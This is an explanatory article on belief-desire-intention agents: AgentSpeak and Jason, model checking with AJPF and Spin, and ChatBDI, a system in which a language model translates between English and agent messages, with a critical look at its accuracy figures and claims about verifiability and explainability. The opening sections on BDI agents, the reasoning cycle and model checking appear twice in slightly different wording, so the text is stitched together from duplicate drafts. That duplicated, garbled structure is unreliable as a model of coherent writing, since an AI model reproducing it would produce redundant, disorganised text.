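# Implemented BDI agents that use language models, and what their authors claim about verifiability

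## BDI agents and what it means to verify one

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a design for computer programs that choose their own actions. A BDI agent stores statements it takes to be true, adopts goals, and commits to plans for reaching them. The model is based on a philosophical theory of human practical reasoning that Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s, in which intentions are formed from beliefs and desires and directly cause action. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later expressed the model in a formal logic. Programming languages for BDI agents followed, and engineers have since used these agents to control spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots.

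BDI agents are appealing partly because a person can read their rules and look up why an agent chose one plan over another. For some agent languages, a tool can also prove statements about every choice the program could make. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text, have no such rules to inspect, but they can handle ordinary speech and situations no programmer wrote rules for. Since 2023, several groups have combined BDI agents with language models.

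### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

Beliefs, desires and intentions are data that a BDI program stores. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of the field, describes beliefs as the agent's view of its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of the world that the agent aims at, and they may conflict. For example, a robot can want to be both at its charging dock and on a different floor. Intentions are the desires that the agent has chosen to actively pursue, and they must be consistent with one another. Pursuing an intention usually means having picked a plan. In most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans in advance, and the agent's skill lies in choosing among them.

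AgentSpeak, a language that Rao introduced in 1996, gives all this a compact notation. The interpreter that people most often use to run it is Jason. An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs (the belief base) and a list of plans (the plan library). Here is a plan for a delivery robot:

`+!deliver(X) : available(X) <- fetch(X)`

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means "has just been added" and the exclamation mark means "a goal to achieve", so `+!deliver(X)` means that the agent has just acquired the goal of delivering some item X. The context, `available(X)`, sits between the colon and the arrow and is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body, after the arrow, contains the steps to carry out, here a single action. The whole line means "when you get the goal of delivering X, and you believe that X is available, fetch X." A real plan would go on to carry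 the item somewhere.

The interpreter runs the program in a loop, the reasoning cycle. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, describe the cycle in detail. For the robot, with a parcel to deliver, one pass goes like this:

1. The robot reads its sensors, which report a parcel on the shelf. A belief revision function adds `available(parcel)` to the belief base, and every change in beliefs puts an event on a list.
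2. A selection function takes one event from the list. Suppose that it takes `+!deliver(parcel)`, because an earlier plan has just set that goal.
3. The interpreter compares the event with the trigger of every plan. The plans that match are the relevant ones. The delivery plan matches, with X standing for the parcel.
4. The interpreter tests the context of each relevant plan against the belief base. The plans that pass are applicable.
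5. A second selection function picks one applicable plan and places it in an intention, which is a stack of partly completed plans.
6. A third selection function picks one intention and executes the next step in it. The robot's motors receive the command `fetch(parcel)`. The body is now empty, so the interpreter removes the plan and the goal that gave rise to it.

If the belief `available(parcel)` were missing at step 4, the plan would be relevant but not applicable, so it would not make the robot fetch anything. The interpreter tests the context when it selects the plan and then carries out one step per cycle, so a proof cannot assume that the belief that justified a longer plan still holds by its fifth step. The AgentSpeak definition also leaves the three selection functions open, and Jason's users can write their own in Java, so a guarantee about the program in general has to cover every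 choice those functions might make.

### What a model checker explores

Testing runs a program on some cases. Model checking automatically searches all the states that a program, or a model of it, can reach, to see whether a stated property holds in every possible run. If the property fails, the search produces a run that violates it. Theorem proving can also prove that a property holds in all runs, but it usually needs an expert to guide it, which is largely why researchers on agent programs turned to model checking.

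The first tools translated agent programs into languages that existing checkers could read. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) defined AgentSpeak(F), a variant of AgentSpeak meant for this purpose, and showed how to translate its programs into Promela, the input language of the checker Spin. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, a later paper by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, added a second method, which translates the programs into Java and checks them with Java PathFinder. In both cases the user writes the property in a simplified BDI logic, which can express belief, intention and time.

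Each agent language needs its own translation of this kind. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a more general tool. It includes a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, from which a developer can assemble an interpreter for a given BDI language. AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, is built on top of the library and can query those classes. *Gwendolen* (Dennis and Farwer) describes a language developed alongside the library to test it. The language resembles AgentSpeak in most respects, and its plans have triggers, guards (conditions on beliefs) and bodies. Dennis and Farwer wrote that it was "not intended for use as an actual programming language", though a customised version later ran a satellite controller.

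AJPF checks the agent program itself as it runs in its interpreter. Java PathFinder executes the program on a virtual machine that can return to earlier states. Where execution could continue in more than one way, for instance because either of two agents might act first, the machine follows one branch, then returns and follows the others. It stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already visited. An automaton built from the property being checked advances in step with the program, and AJPF generally consults it at the end of each full reasoning cycle. The method assumes a finite number of distinct states.

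The properties combine "always" and "eventually" with statements that the agent believes something, has a goal, has performed an action, or intends something. An agent intends something when it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. A piece of code called the logical consequence test determines whether the agent counts as believing something, and Gwendolen's interpreter calls the same test to decide whether a plan's guard is satisfied. So when AJPF reports that an agent adopts a plan only if it believes something, "believes" has the same meaning in the report as in the running program, and much of the proof's value depends on this.

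Verifying even a small program can take hours. In one standard example, two robots clear two pieces of garbage from a five-by-five grid. The property to check was that at some point the first robot intends to resume its search and believes that it is checking the grid. According to figures that Dennis and colleagues collected in 2011, this took 65 seconds and 333,413 states with the older translation to Spin, 18 hours and 236,946 states with the older translation to Java, and 9 hours and 23,655 states with AJPF. The two Java figures are hard to compare because Java PathFinder had changed in the meantime, but Spin was far faster than either. In their other scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. Most of those programs had a handful of agents, and Dennis and colleagues claimed only that it was feasible to verify simple properties of such systems.

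A proof about an agent program also assumes that the interpreter follows the rules of the language, which nobody in this line of work had proved. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged this about their own version of GOAL, another BDI language. Bordini and Hübner wrote in 2007 that they had released Jason after very little testing, and hoped that someone might eventually model-check it. A program that runs in Jason also doesn't automatically run in AJPF, whose interpreter for AgentSpeak was still in development in 2011. An agent written in a BDI language therefore may not be checkable with an existing tool, and making it checkable can take months of work.

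### Why the proof is about beliefs and choices

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that nobody can prove a machine in the physical world will do the right thing, but that a narrower guarantee is both possible and useful. Using □ for "at every moment", they replace the global property □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with the local property □ B ¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". They read the local formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stronger than that, because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the English reading but not the formula. Under either reading, the proof is about the agent's beliefs rather than the world, and it rules out the agent choosing an option it believes is unsafe.

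In their first example, a robot searches a grid for a person buried in rubble and may leave once it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The checker needs a description of what the sensors might report, and the example assumes as little as possible. Each time the robot checks, it may or may not see a human, in any order. This covers any arrangement of rubble, because the rubble can affect the robot only through those two reports. With this assumption, AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes that the human is found or that the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The property language can't express "for every square" in general, so the second property lists the squares of a three-by-three grid individually, and the proof covers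 only that grid.

Neither result proves that the robot finds anyone. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the human exactly when they share a square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays put. With these added, a separate logic prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. Without the assumption that the human stays put, the derivation fails, since the two could keep missing each other. I think the strongest argument for the method is that it makes such assumptions explicit, whereas a model of the whole environment would leave them implicit in its code. An engineer can then test, for example, whether a sensor is reliable.

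## BDI agents and what it means to verify one

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a design for computer programs that choose their own actions. A BDI agent stores statements that it treats as true, adopts goals, and commits to plans for reaching them. The model is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s theory of human practical reasoning, in which intentions, formed from beliefs and desires, directly cause action. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later formalized the model in logic. Programming languages for BDI agents followed, and engineers have since used these agents to control spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots.

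Part of the appeal of BDI agents is that people can read their rules to see why an agent chose one plan over another. For some agent languages, a tool can also prove statements about every choice the program could make. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce text, have no such rules to read, but they can handle ordinary speech and situations that no programmer wrote rules for. Since 2023, several groups have combined BDI agents with language models.

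### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

Beliefs, desires and intentions are data that the program holds. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in their survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe beliefs as the agent's view of its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of the world that the agent aims at, and they may conflict. For example, a robot's desires might include being on the third floor and being at its charging dock on another floor. Intentions are the desires that the agent has adopted for active pursuit, and they must be consistent with one another. To pursue an intention, the agent usually picks a plan. In most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans in advance and the agent chooses among them.

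AgentSpeak, a language that Rao introduced in 1996, gives all this a compact notation. The interpreter that people most often use to run it is Jason. An AgentSpeak program consists of some initial beliefs (the belief base) and a list of plans (the plan library). Here is a plan for a delivery robot:

`+!deliver(X) : available(X) <- fetch(X)`

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign marks an addition and the exclamation mark means "a goal to achieve", so `+!deliver(X)` means that the agent acquires the goal of delivering some item X. The context, `available(X)`, is between the colon and the arrow and is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body, after the arrow, contains the steps to carry out, here a single action. The whole line means "when you get the goal of delivering X, and you believe that X is available, fetch X." A real plan would also include steps to carry the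 item somewhere.

The interpreter runs the program in a loop, the reasoning cycle, which Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, describe in detail. For the robot, with a parcel to deliver, one pass goes like this:

1. The robot's sensors report a parcel on the shelf. A belief revision function adds `available(parcel)` to the belief base, and every change in beliefs puts an event on a list.
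2. A selection function takes one event from the list. Suppose that it takes `+!deliver(parcel)`, because an earlier plan has just set that goal.
3. The interpreter compares the event with the trigger of every plan. The plans that match are the relevant ones. The delivery plan matches, with X standing for the parcel.
4. The interpreter tests the context of each relevant plan against the belief base. The plans that pass are applicable.
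5. A second selection function picks one applicable plan and places it in an intention, which is a stack of partly completed plans.
6. A third selection function picks one intention and executes the next step in it. The robot's motors receive the command `fetch(parcel)`. The body is now empty, so the interpreter removes the plan and the goal that gave rise to it.

If the belief `available(parcel)` were missing at step 4, the plan would be relevant but not applicable, and it would not make the robot fetch anything. Two further details affect what can be proved. The interpreter tests the context when it selects the plan and then carries out one step per cycle, so the belief that justified a longer plan may be gone by the fifth step. The AgentSpeak definition also leaves the three selection functions open. Jason's users can write their own in Java, so a guarantee about the program in general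 has to cover every choice those functions might make.

### What a model checker explores

Testing runs a program on only some cases. Model checking automatically searches all the states that a program, or a model of it, can reach, to see whether a stated property holds in every possible run. If the property fails, the search produces a run that violates it. Theorem proving can also show whether a property holds in every run, but it usually needs an expert to guide it, which is largely why researchers on agent programs turned to model checking.

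The first tools translated agent programs into languages that existing checkers could read. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) defined AgentSpeak(F), a variant of AgentSpeak designed for this, and showed how to translate its programs into Promela, the input language of the Spin checker. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* also describes translating them into Java and checking them with Java PathFinder. The user writes the property to be checked in a simplified BDI logic with operators for belief, intention and time.

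A translation of this kind works for only one agent language. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built a more general tool. They wrote a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, from which a developer can assemble an interpreter for a given BDI language, and added AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder that can query those classes. *Gwendolen*, by Dennis and Farwer, describes a language developed alongside the library to test it. Gwendolen mostly resembles AgentSpeak, but when no plan applies to a goal, its interpreter posts an event that marks the problem, and another plan can respond to that event. Dennis and Farwer wrote that the language was "not intended for use as an actual programming language", though a customised version later ran a satellite controller.

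AJPF checks the agent program itself as it runs in its interpreter. Java PathFinder executes the program on a virtual machine that can backtrack. Where execution could branch, for instance because either of two agents might move first, the machine follows one branch, then returns and follows the others. It drops a path when it reaches a state it has already visited. An automaton built from the property being verified advances in step with the program, and AJPF generally checks the automaton at the end of each full reasoning cycle. The method requires a finite number of states.

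The properties combine "always" and "eventually" with statements that the agent believes something, has a goal, has performed an action, or intends something. An agent intends something if it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. The code for the logical consequence test determines what counts as believing, and Gwendolen's interpreter calls that same test to decide whether a plan's context holds. So when AJPF reports that an agent adopts a plan only if it believes something, "believes" means the same thing in the report as in the running program, and much of the proof's value depends on this.

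Verification can be slow even for small programs. In one standard example, two robots clear two pieces of garbage from a five-by-five grid. The property to check was that at some point the first robot intends to resume its search and believes that it is checking the grid. In figures that Dennis and colleagues collected in 2011, the older translation to Spin checked this property in 65 seconds over 333,413 states. The older translation to Java took 18 hours over 236,946 states, and AJPF took 9 hours over 23,655. The two Java-based figures are hard to compare because Java PathFinder had changed in the meantime, but Spin was clearly far faster. In other scenarios the number of states grew exponentially as the team added agents, and they claimed only that it was feasible to verify simple properties of small systems.

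A proof about an agent program carries over to the running agent only if the interpreter follows the rules of the language. Dennis and colleagues said they had not proved this for their own version of GOAL, another BDI language. Bordini and Hübner wrote in 2007 that they had released Jason after very little testing, and hoped that someone might eventually model-check it. A program that runs in Jason also does not automatically run in AJPF, whose interpreter for AgentSpeak was still in development in 2011. So a program written in a BDI language cannot necessarily be checked with an existing tool. Someone may first have to build a suitable interpreter, though this may not take long, since the AJPF team built their GOAL interpreter in about two weeks.

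### Why the proof is about beliefs and choices

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that nobody can prove exhaustively that a machine in the physical world will do the right thing, but that a narrower guarantee is possible and useful. Using □ for "at every moment", they replace the global property □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with the local one □ B ¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". They read the local formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stronger than this reading, since an agent with no opinion either way would satisfy the English but not the symbols. Both versions describe the agent's beliefs rather than the world itself. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately picks an option it believes is unsafe.

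Their first example has a robot searching a grid for a person buried in rubble. The robot may leave once it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The team assumed as little as possible about the sensors. Each time the robot checks, it may or may not see a human, and these results can come in any order. This covers any arrangement of rubble, because the rubble can affect the robot only through one of those two results. AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes that the human is found or that the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The property language has no general way to say "for every square", so the team listed the squares of a three-by-three grid individually, and the second proof covers only that grid.

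Neither result proves that the robot finds anyone. To prove that, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions about the world: the robot believes it sees the human exactly when they share a square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays put. With these assumptions, a separate logic prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. Without the last one the derivation fails, because the robot and the human could keep missing each other. The best argument for the method is probably that it makes such assumptions explicit, so an engineer knows to test, for example, whether a sensor is reliable.

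A property of the same kind for the delivery robot is that it adopts the delivery plan only when it believes the item is available. For the one-line program, this follows directly from step 4 of the cycle, given that the plan's context is `available(X)` and that the interpreter tests it against the belief base. It is less obvious in a program with several delivery plans, because one of them may have a laxer context. Suppose a clerk took the parcel ten minutes ago and the robot's sensors missed it. The robot believes the parcel is available, adopts the plan and finds an empty shelf, but the property still holds. Proving that the robot sets out only when the parcel is there would require the additional assumption that its belief about the parcel is correct.

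Turning the English sentence into a formula also takes care, because the formula has to refer to the moment when the robot adopts the plan. The formula □ (I deliver(parcel) → B available(parcel)), where I means "intends", is too strong because it requires the robot to believe that the parcel is available whenever it intends to deliver it. Halfway through a plan with several steps, the robot might see that the parcel has gone and briefly hold the intention without the belief, even though it adopted the plan properly.

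### Correctness, explainability and verification

Writers on BDI agents often list the design's advantages together. Agiollo and Omicini, for example, cite an earlier argument that such agents offer robust behaviour, intelligibility and verifiability. These properties require different kinds of evidence, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

Correctness is the loosest of the terms. It may mean measured success, such as a robot bringing the right parcel in 47 of 50 trials. Showing this takes a set of tasks, a criterion of success fixed beforehand, enough runs to rule out luck, and preferably a comparison with another system. The results support conclusions about cases like the ones tried. But "correct" may also mean that someone has proved how the program behaves.

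An explainability claim is a claim that people can find out from the system what it did, or why. BDI programs make this easier because they represent the reasons for a choice as data. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records what a Jason agent does, turns the log into a narrative in plain sentences, and answers a question about an event by picking out the earlier events that caused it. The framework calls for three versions of the narrative, for developers, designers and end users. The prototype produces only the first two, because the third needs domain knowledge that the log does not contain. The paper also points out that an explanation is only as good as its definition of "caused". A readable log is therefore only partial evidence that the record contains the actual causes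 of a decision, and it does not test whether the intended readers can use the record to answer their questions. Evidence for an explainability claim should show both.

A verification claim states that a particular property of the agent has been, or can be, proved. If the property has been proved, there should be a formula that expresses it, the program or model that the tool checked, the tool's result, and a list of assumptions about inputs from outside the agent. If the claim is only that the property can be proved, there should at least be a precise semantics for every component the property depends on and a way to put the program into a form that a checker accepts. A general claim that BDI agents are verifiable does not establish that each new one is.

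Even a finished proof may guarantee less than it seems to. A delivery robot that never delivers anything satisfies the toy property, because it never adopts the plan. Ordinary trials would expose this failure, as would checking a second property, that the robot eventually adopts the plan when it has the goal and believes the item is available.

### Which systems count

A system counts as a BDI agent here if its beliefs, goals and plans are explicit structures that a program manages. Systems that meet this test and also use a language model include ChatBDI, a robot that takes spoken commands, a simulated child for training helpline counsellors, ASTRA, NatBDI, JaKtA and an agent from Utah. For each of them, one can reasonably ask whether a proof about the rule-based part would still hold. Agiollo and Omicini also include language-model agents whose designers never mention BDI, arguing that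 a running text about the world can be mapped onto a belief base. Their broader definition is reasonable for a survey of ideas but too broad for verification, because a checker needs an actual belief base to query.

The same test excludes work that only prompts a model to list its beliefs, desires and intentions before it answers. Gondo and colleagues (2024) do this for AIWolf, a version of the hidden-role game Werewolf for computer players, and the "verification" in their title means testing how well a model reasons. Nothing in this set-up makes the model act on the beliefs it lists. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to meeting the test. It presents an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets a program record, for instance, which belief motivated a desire and when an intention was valid. In one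 line of experiments, the team gave the vocabulary to language models to see whether it helped them detect logical inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. In a separate line, they connected it to SEMAS, a rule-based reasoning platform, where statements in a web data format become an agent's beliefs and vice versa. The second line involves explicit beliefs in a running agent, but it doesn't use the language models.

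## ChatBDI: a language model translates between people and agents

ChatBDI uses a language model only as a translator. A person types an ordinary sentence to a Jason agent, and the model turns it into the kind of message that Jason agents already send each other. The model also turns the agent's own messages into sentences. In between, the agent chooses its actions as it always did, by matching events against its plans. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *ChatBDI*, outlined the system in a two-page abstract. The full design and an evaluation followed later that year, from Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*

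One earlier system, Dial4JaCa, connected Jason to chatbots through Google's Dialogflow, which needs training data for each new domain. Gatti and colleagues wanted a system that developers could attach to any existing Jason program without training data or changes to the program. They expected that users could then join a group of software agents as if they were agents themselves, and that both users and developers could follow the agents' messages to each other and ask the agents about their behaviour.

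### Messages between agents

Jason agents communicate in a variant of the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), a message format from the 1990s. KQML follows speech act theory, the study of how people do things by speaking, such as ordering or asking. A message has a sender, a receiver, a label for the kind of speech act, and a content, which is a single logical statement. ChatBDI relies mainly on these labels:

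- `tell`: the sender wants the receiver to believe the content. Jason adds the content to the receiver's belief base and notes who sent it.
- `achieve`: the sender asks the receiver to make the content true. Jason adds the content to the receiver's goals.
- `askOne`: the sender wants one belief of the receiver's that matches the content. A variant, `askAll`, requests every match.
- `tellHow`: the content is a plan, and Jason adds it to the receiver's plan library.
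- `askHow`: the content is a trigger, and the receiver sends back a plan that has this trigger.

Messages can therefore change an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. For the delivery robot, a `tell` message with the content `available(parcel)` supplies the belief that the delivery plan requires, and an `achieve` message with the content `deliver(parcel)` sets the goal that triggers that plan. In ChatBDI, a language model writes some of these messages, so it can have a lot of influence over what an agent does without any change to the agent's reasoning cycle.

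### From a sentence to a message

An extra Jason agent, ChatBDInt, sits between the chat window and the other agents. In the team's main example, a user named giacomo wants to let the agent maria know about a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. He types this in plain English, and the process runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatBDInt asks maria for its vocabulary. The agent returns its current beliefs, the triggers of its plans, and the conditions in its plan contexts. Here maria already has the belief `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`, and another with gaps in it, `bid(flight, june, 2, From, To, Price)`.
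2. An embedding model converts the sentence and each item of the vocabulary into lists of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ChatBDInt compares the sentence with every item and keeps the nearest literal (a literal is a simple logical statement, such as one of these bids).
3. If no literal lies within a preset distance, ChatBDInt shows the user a "not understood" notice and stops.
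4. The language model classifies the speech act. Since giacomo is sharing information, the right label is `tell`.
5. The model receives the nearest literal together with the sentence, and an instruction to modify the literal to fit the sentence. The correct result is `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.
6. ChatBDInt sends the message to maria with giacomo as the sender. Jason adds the new bid to maria's beliefs, and this may trigger one of maria's plans.

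The old bids are important in step 5 because they give the model a format to copy, so it only has to replace the values. The English sentence doesn't specify that the month comes before the day, or that the price comes last and without a currency. Without an old bid, the model might invent a sensible format that matches none of maria's plans.

Users address one agent by typing an @ sign and the agent's name, as giacomo does in the example. If a user writes to everyone at once, ChatBDInt searches the combined vocabulary of all the agents.

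### Plans that the programmer did not write

The programmer who wrote maria gave it no plan for reporting its vocabulary, so ChatBDInt supplies one when the system starts. It uses `tellHow` to send every agent plans for reporting its vocabulary, handing over its complete plan library, and notifying ChatBDInt when it receives a message it cannot process. After such a notification, the user sees that the agent did not understand and can rephrase. Gatti and colleagues call this set-up phase "chattification". Afterwards, ChatBDInt can trigger the new plans by sending an `achieve` message.

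The process changes no source files, so the method also works on old programs. But the running agent now has plans that its source file lacks, and anyone applying a proof about the original program has to account for them.

The team tested ChatBDI on examples that other people had published, to avoid building a program that happened to suit their tool. They report only minor technical adjustments, such as delays so that everything starts in the right order. For one example, a domestic robot, they also changed how the agents connect to their environment. In an example from the earlier abstract, a user asks an agent (also named giacomo) to have a house built. The agent had no plan for receiving such a request, so Gatti and colleagues added two plans to its code. A typed request then led the agent to hold an auction among building companies, as in the original program, and the house was built.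 This doesn't contradict the claim about chattification, since the translation itself needed no edits, but it does show that ChatBDI can only deliver a request, and the agent needs a suitable plan to act on it.

Messages from an agent to a person go through fewer steps. The agent sends a KQML message, ChatBDInt passes it to the language model with an instruction to write a corresponding sentence, and the sentence appears in the chat. Gatti and colleagues consider this the easier direction because the message already includes the label of its speech act and programmers usually choose names that mean something in English. Names like `p3` would give the model much less information.

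Their second published example, an auction, translates in both directions. An auctioneer announces what it wants, the participants reply with prices, and the auctioneer broadcasts the winner. The code does not depend on the names or number of the bidders, so a human could join the software agents. In the run the team shows, the human placed two bids and won with the second. The auctioneer handled his messages like any other bidder's, and the chat showed him the other agents' bids.

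The translation code is separate from the agents, so a developer can replace it. The first prototype used CodeGemma, a language model for programming, and the later one used the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small enough to run on a laptop. According to the abstract, conventional chatbot software such as Rasa or Dialogflow may be preferable to a language model in high-security settings.

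### How often the translation is right

The team tested the translation from English to KQML on a new dataset covering ten domains, including banking, cooking, car control and house building. Each domain has 20 to 30 sentences, each labelled with the correct speech act and content. The team ran several models at six temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), all on a 2021 laptop.

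| Step | Average over all runs | Best model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest literal | 82.9% | 87.3% | 0.055 s |
| Classifying the speech act | 63.6% | above 90% | 1.4 s |
| Writing the exact content | 25.2% | 45% | 9.3 s |
| Speech act and content both right | 17.5% | not reported | 10.7 s |

Gatti and colleagues report evaluating the first step on 3,435 sentences and the second on about 96,000 items, but the domain counts add up to only 229 distinct sentences. Since 3,435 is exactly 15 times 229, it presumably counts each sentence once per configuration. Repeated runs are good for comparing models and settings, but they don't show how the system handles phrasings outside those 229.

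However, the averages include weak models that no developer would choose. The best model for speech acts was Qwen3 with eight billion parameters, and the best for content was the Qwen2.5 model that the prototype already used. A developer could combine the two, but at most 45% of the messages could then be right in both respects, because no model got the content right more often than that.

Some of the errors in content are trivial. In one case, the model used the wrong capitalisation and quotation marks, which simple post-processing would fix. In others, it left a variable where a specific value belonged, or used the wrong predicate (the name in front of the brackets, such as `bid`). The team acknowledges that some errors were subtler and would be hard to spot and fix. A little engineering could probably raise the 25.2% figure, though it's hard to say by how much.

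The scoring was also lenient because it ignored what the team calls formatting noise, which includes "number masking", a term they do not define. If this means that they replaced numbers with a placeholder before comparing the answers, a bid of 225 euros would count as a correct translation of a bid of 255, even though the price is the most important part of a message in an auction.

In addition, according to the description of the test, the model received the domain's literals that share a predicate with the correct one, so it had the right kind of template to copy when it wrote the content. A real user's sentence goes through the embedding search first, and when the search picks the wrong literal, the model has the wrong template to copy. The complete process would therefore probably do somewhat worse than 17.5%.

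Errors in the speech act have different consequences from errors in the content. Most speech-act errors came from questions phrased as statements or commands. In one example, the user's question contained the word "tell" and the model labelled it `tell`. Suppose someone types "tell me whether the parcel is available" to the delivery robot, and the model makes the same mistake. Instead of answering, the robot acquires the belief `available(parcel)`. If it also has the goal of delivering the parcel, it will set off for the shelf. Jason records that the belief came from the user, but the delivery plan, as written, accepts the belief from any source.

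The experiment covered `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll`, but not `achieve`, the label for messages that give an agent a goal. This is a serious gap because every user command depends on `achieve`, including the request to build a house. Nobody has published figures on how often ChatBDI recognises a command, or how often it mistakes another sentence for one. Users cannot yet teach an agent new plans in English, though Gatti and colleagues intend to add this.

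Three of the same researchers also worked on *Talk2Prolog* (Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), a translator with no language model in it. It uses hand-written grammar rules to turn simple English into Prolog, a logic language whose facts and queries correspond to a Jason agent's beliefs and test goals. The team tested it by entering facts and rules in English and asking questions about them. Talk2Prolog answered 88% correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 95% when it received all the sentences in one prompt with minimal instructions, but between 32% and 74% in the other set-ups, which included translating one sentence at a time. When it translated that way, it tended to express the same idea in different forms, so a question might not match the fact that would have answered it.

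ChatBDI also translates one sentence at a time, and its search for the nearest literal is a sensible remedy for this problem because it gives the model an established form to copy. Talk2Prolog is consistent, but it handles only a narrow range of present-tense sentences, cannot express commands, and produces invalid output, or none, more often than GPT-5.2 does. ChatBDI's and Talk2Prolog's scores are not comparable because the teams used different sentences and tests.

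### How far the agent's program constrains the model

Gatti and colleagues argue that the agent's beliefs, plans and triggers restrict what ChatBDI's language model does, "ensuring coherence with the agent's logic and behavior". Taken literally, this would be a guarantee, not just a claim that ChatBDI translates reasonably well.

The design contains two checks. The distance threshold rejects sentences unrelated to the agent's vocabulary, and the added failure plan reports messages the agent cannot process. A message that is well formed but wrong passes both. If the model swapped the cities and wrote `bid(flight, december, 15, athens, paris, 255)`, the original sentence would still be close to maria's other bids, and maria would accept the result as an ordinary belief.

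In the team's pseudocode, ChatBDInt sends on the model's output without comparing it with the literal that the model was supposed to modify. The experiment suggests that such a comparison would be useful, since the model sometimes produced the wrong predicate even when it had suitable literals to copy. A developer could easily add a rule that rejects any output whose predicate or number of arguments differs from the template's. This would enforce part of the claimed restriction, although it would not catch the swapped cities.

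The team's comparison of conversational systems is more cautious. For systems that combine a BDI agent with a language model, their table lists the drawbacks "Agent intent may be distorted; no control guarantee", along with possible errors in turning English into messages and fragile coherence over several turns. Only a plain BDI agent, which a person would have to address in KQML, gets the entry "always correct" for understanding. The team describes these entries as heuristic rather than empirical, but the table fits their results much better than the word "ensuring". They also accept that Dial4JaCa is more reliable in specialised domains, such as allocating hospital beds, and that ChatBDI gives up some control for generality. The abstract also acknowledges that translations may be wrong and calls for fail-safe mechanisms.

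One can make the narrower claim that the agent acts according to its plans, given the messages it receives. ChatBDI does not change the reasoning cycle, unlike NatBDI, where a language model helps to decide which plans apply. Once a message has reached maria, the usual rules of Jason determine what happens next. The table above gives the evidence on whether those messages reflect what the user meant. The team does not report or claim to have proved any property of an agent that uses ChatBDI.

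Even the narrower claim would not hold for part of the conversation in one proposed variant of ChatBDI. In *MEDiTATe*, a paper about neuroscience and BDI agents, Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi distinguish "deep talk", in which an agent reasons about what the user has said, from "small talk". ChatBDI in its current form supports deep talk. For small talk, they suggest a restricted version in which the language model replies alone and the agent never receives the user's message. A classifier would switch between the two depending on whether a remark seemed serious or chatty. If it mistook a serious question for chat, the user would get a fluent answer unrelated to the agent's beliefs, possibly without any sign of the error. Ferrando and colleagues sketched this version but did not test it.

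### Describing a plan and explaining an action

Gatti and colleagues also claim that ChatBDI makes agents more transparent and explainable. Their main illustration is the domestic robot, a standard Jason example. The robot brings its owner beer and orders more from a supermarket agent when the fridge runs out, but it will not serve more than is healthy. The demonstration includes three kinds of explanation:

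- A user asks a question of everyone, such as which agents are present, and ChatBDInt answers it.
- A user puts a question to one agent, and the agent replies using the triggers of its plans. The robot's answer contains repetitions, because several of its plans share a trigger.
- A user asks how the robot handles a particular goal, such as `has(owner, beer)`. ChatBDInt retrieves the relevant plans, and the language model describes their contexts and the actions in them.

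The last of these comes closest to explaining the robot's behaviour. But suppose the owner asked for a beer an hour ago and never got one. The description would be roughly that the robot fetches a beer if there is one in the fridge and the owner has not had too much, orders more if the fridge is empty, and refuses if the owner has reached the limit. That gives the owner several possible explanations. To find the right one, someone would need to know what the robot believed at the time, which plan Jason selected, and whether that plan failed halfway. The robot's present beliefs may not help, since the supermarket could have delivered more beer in the meantime.

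ChatBDI would give the same description if the owner had never asked for a beer, because the plan it retrieves describes what the agent would do under certain conditions. Explaining why the agent acted on a particular occasion requires a record of that occasion.

ChatBDI's three developers now seem to agree. *AgentSpeaX*, by a team that includes all three, (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) argues that an explanation should account for what the agent did at run time, not what its abstract plans suggest it should have done. The paper mentions ChatBDI among the systems that add generated language to BDI agents, and says that explanations still need grounding in what the agent executed.

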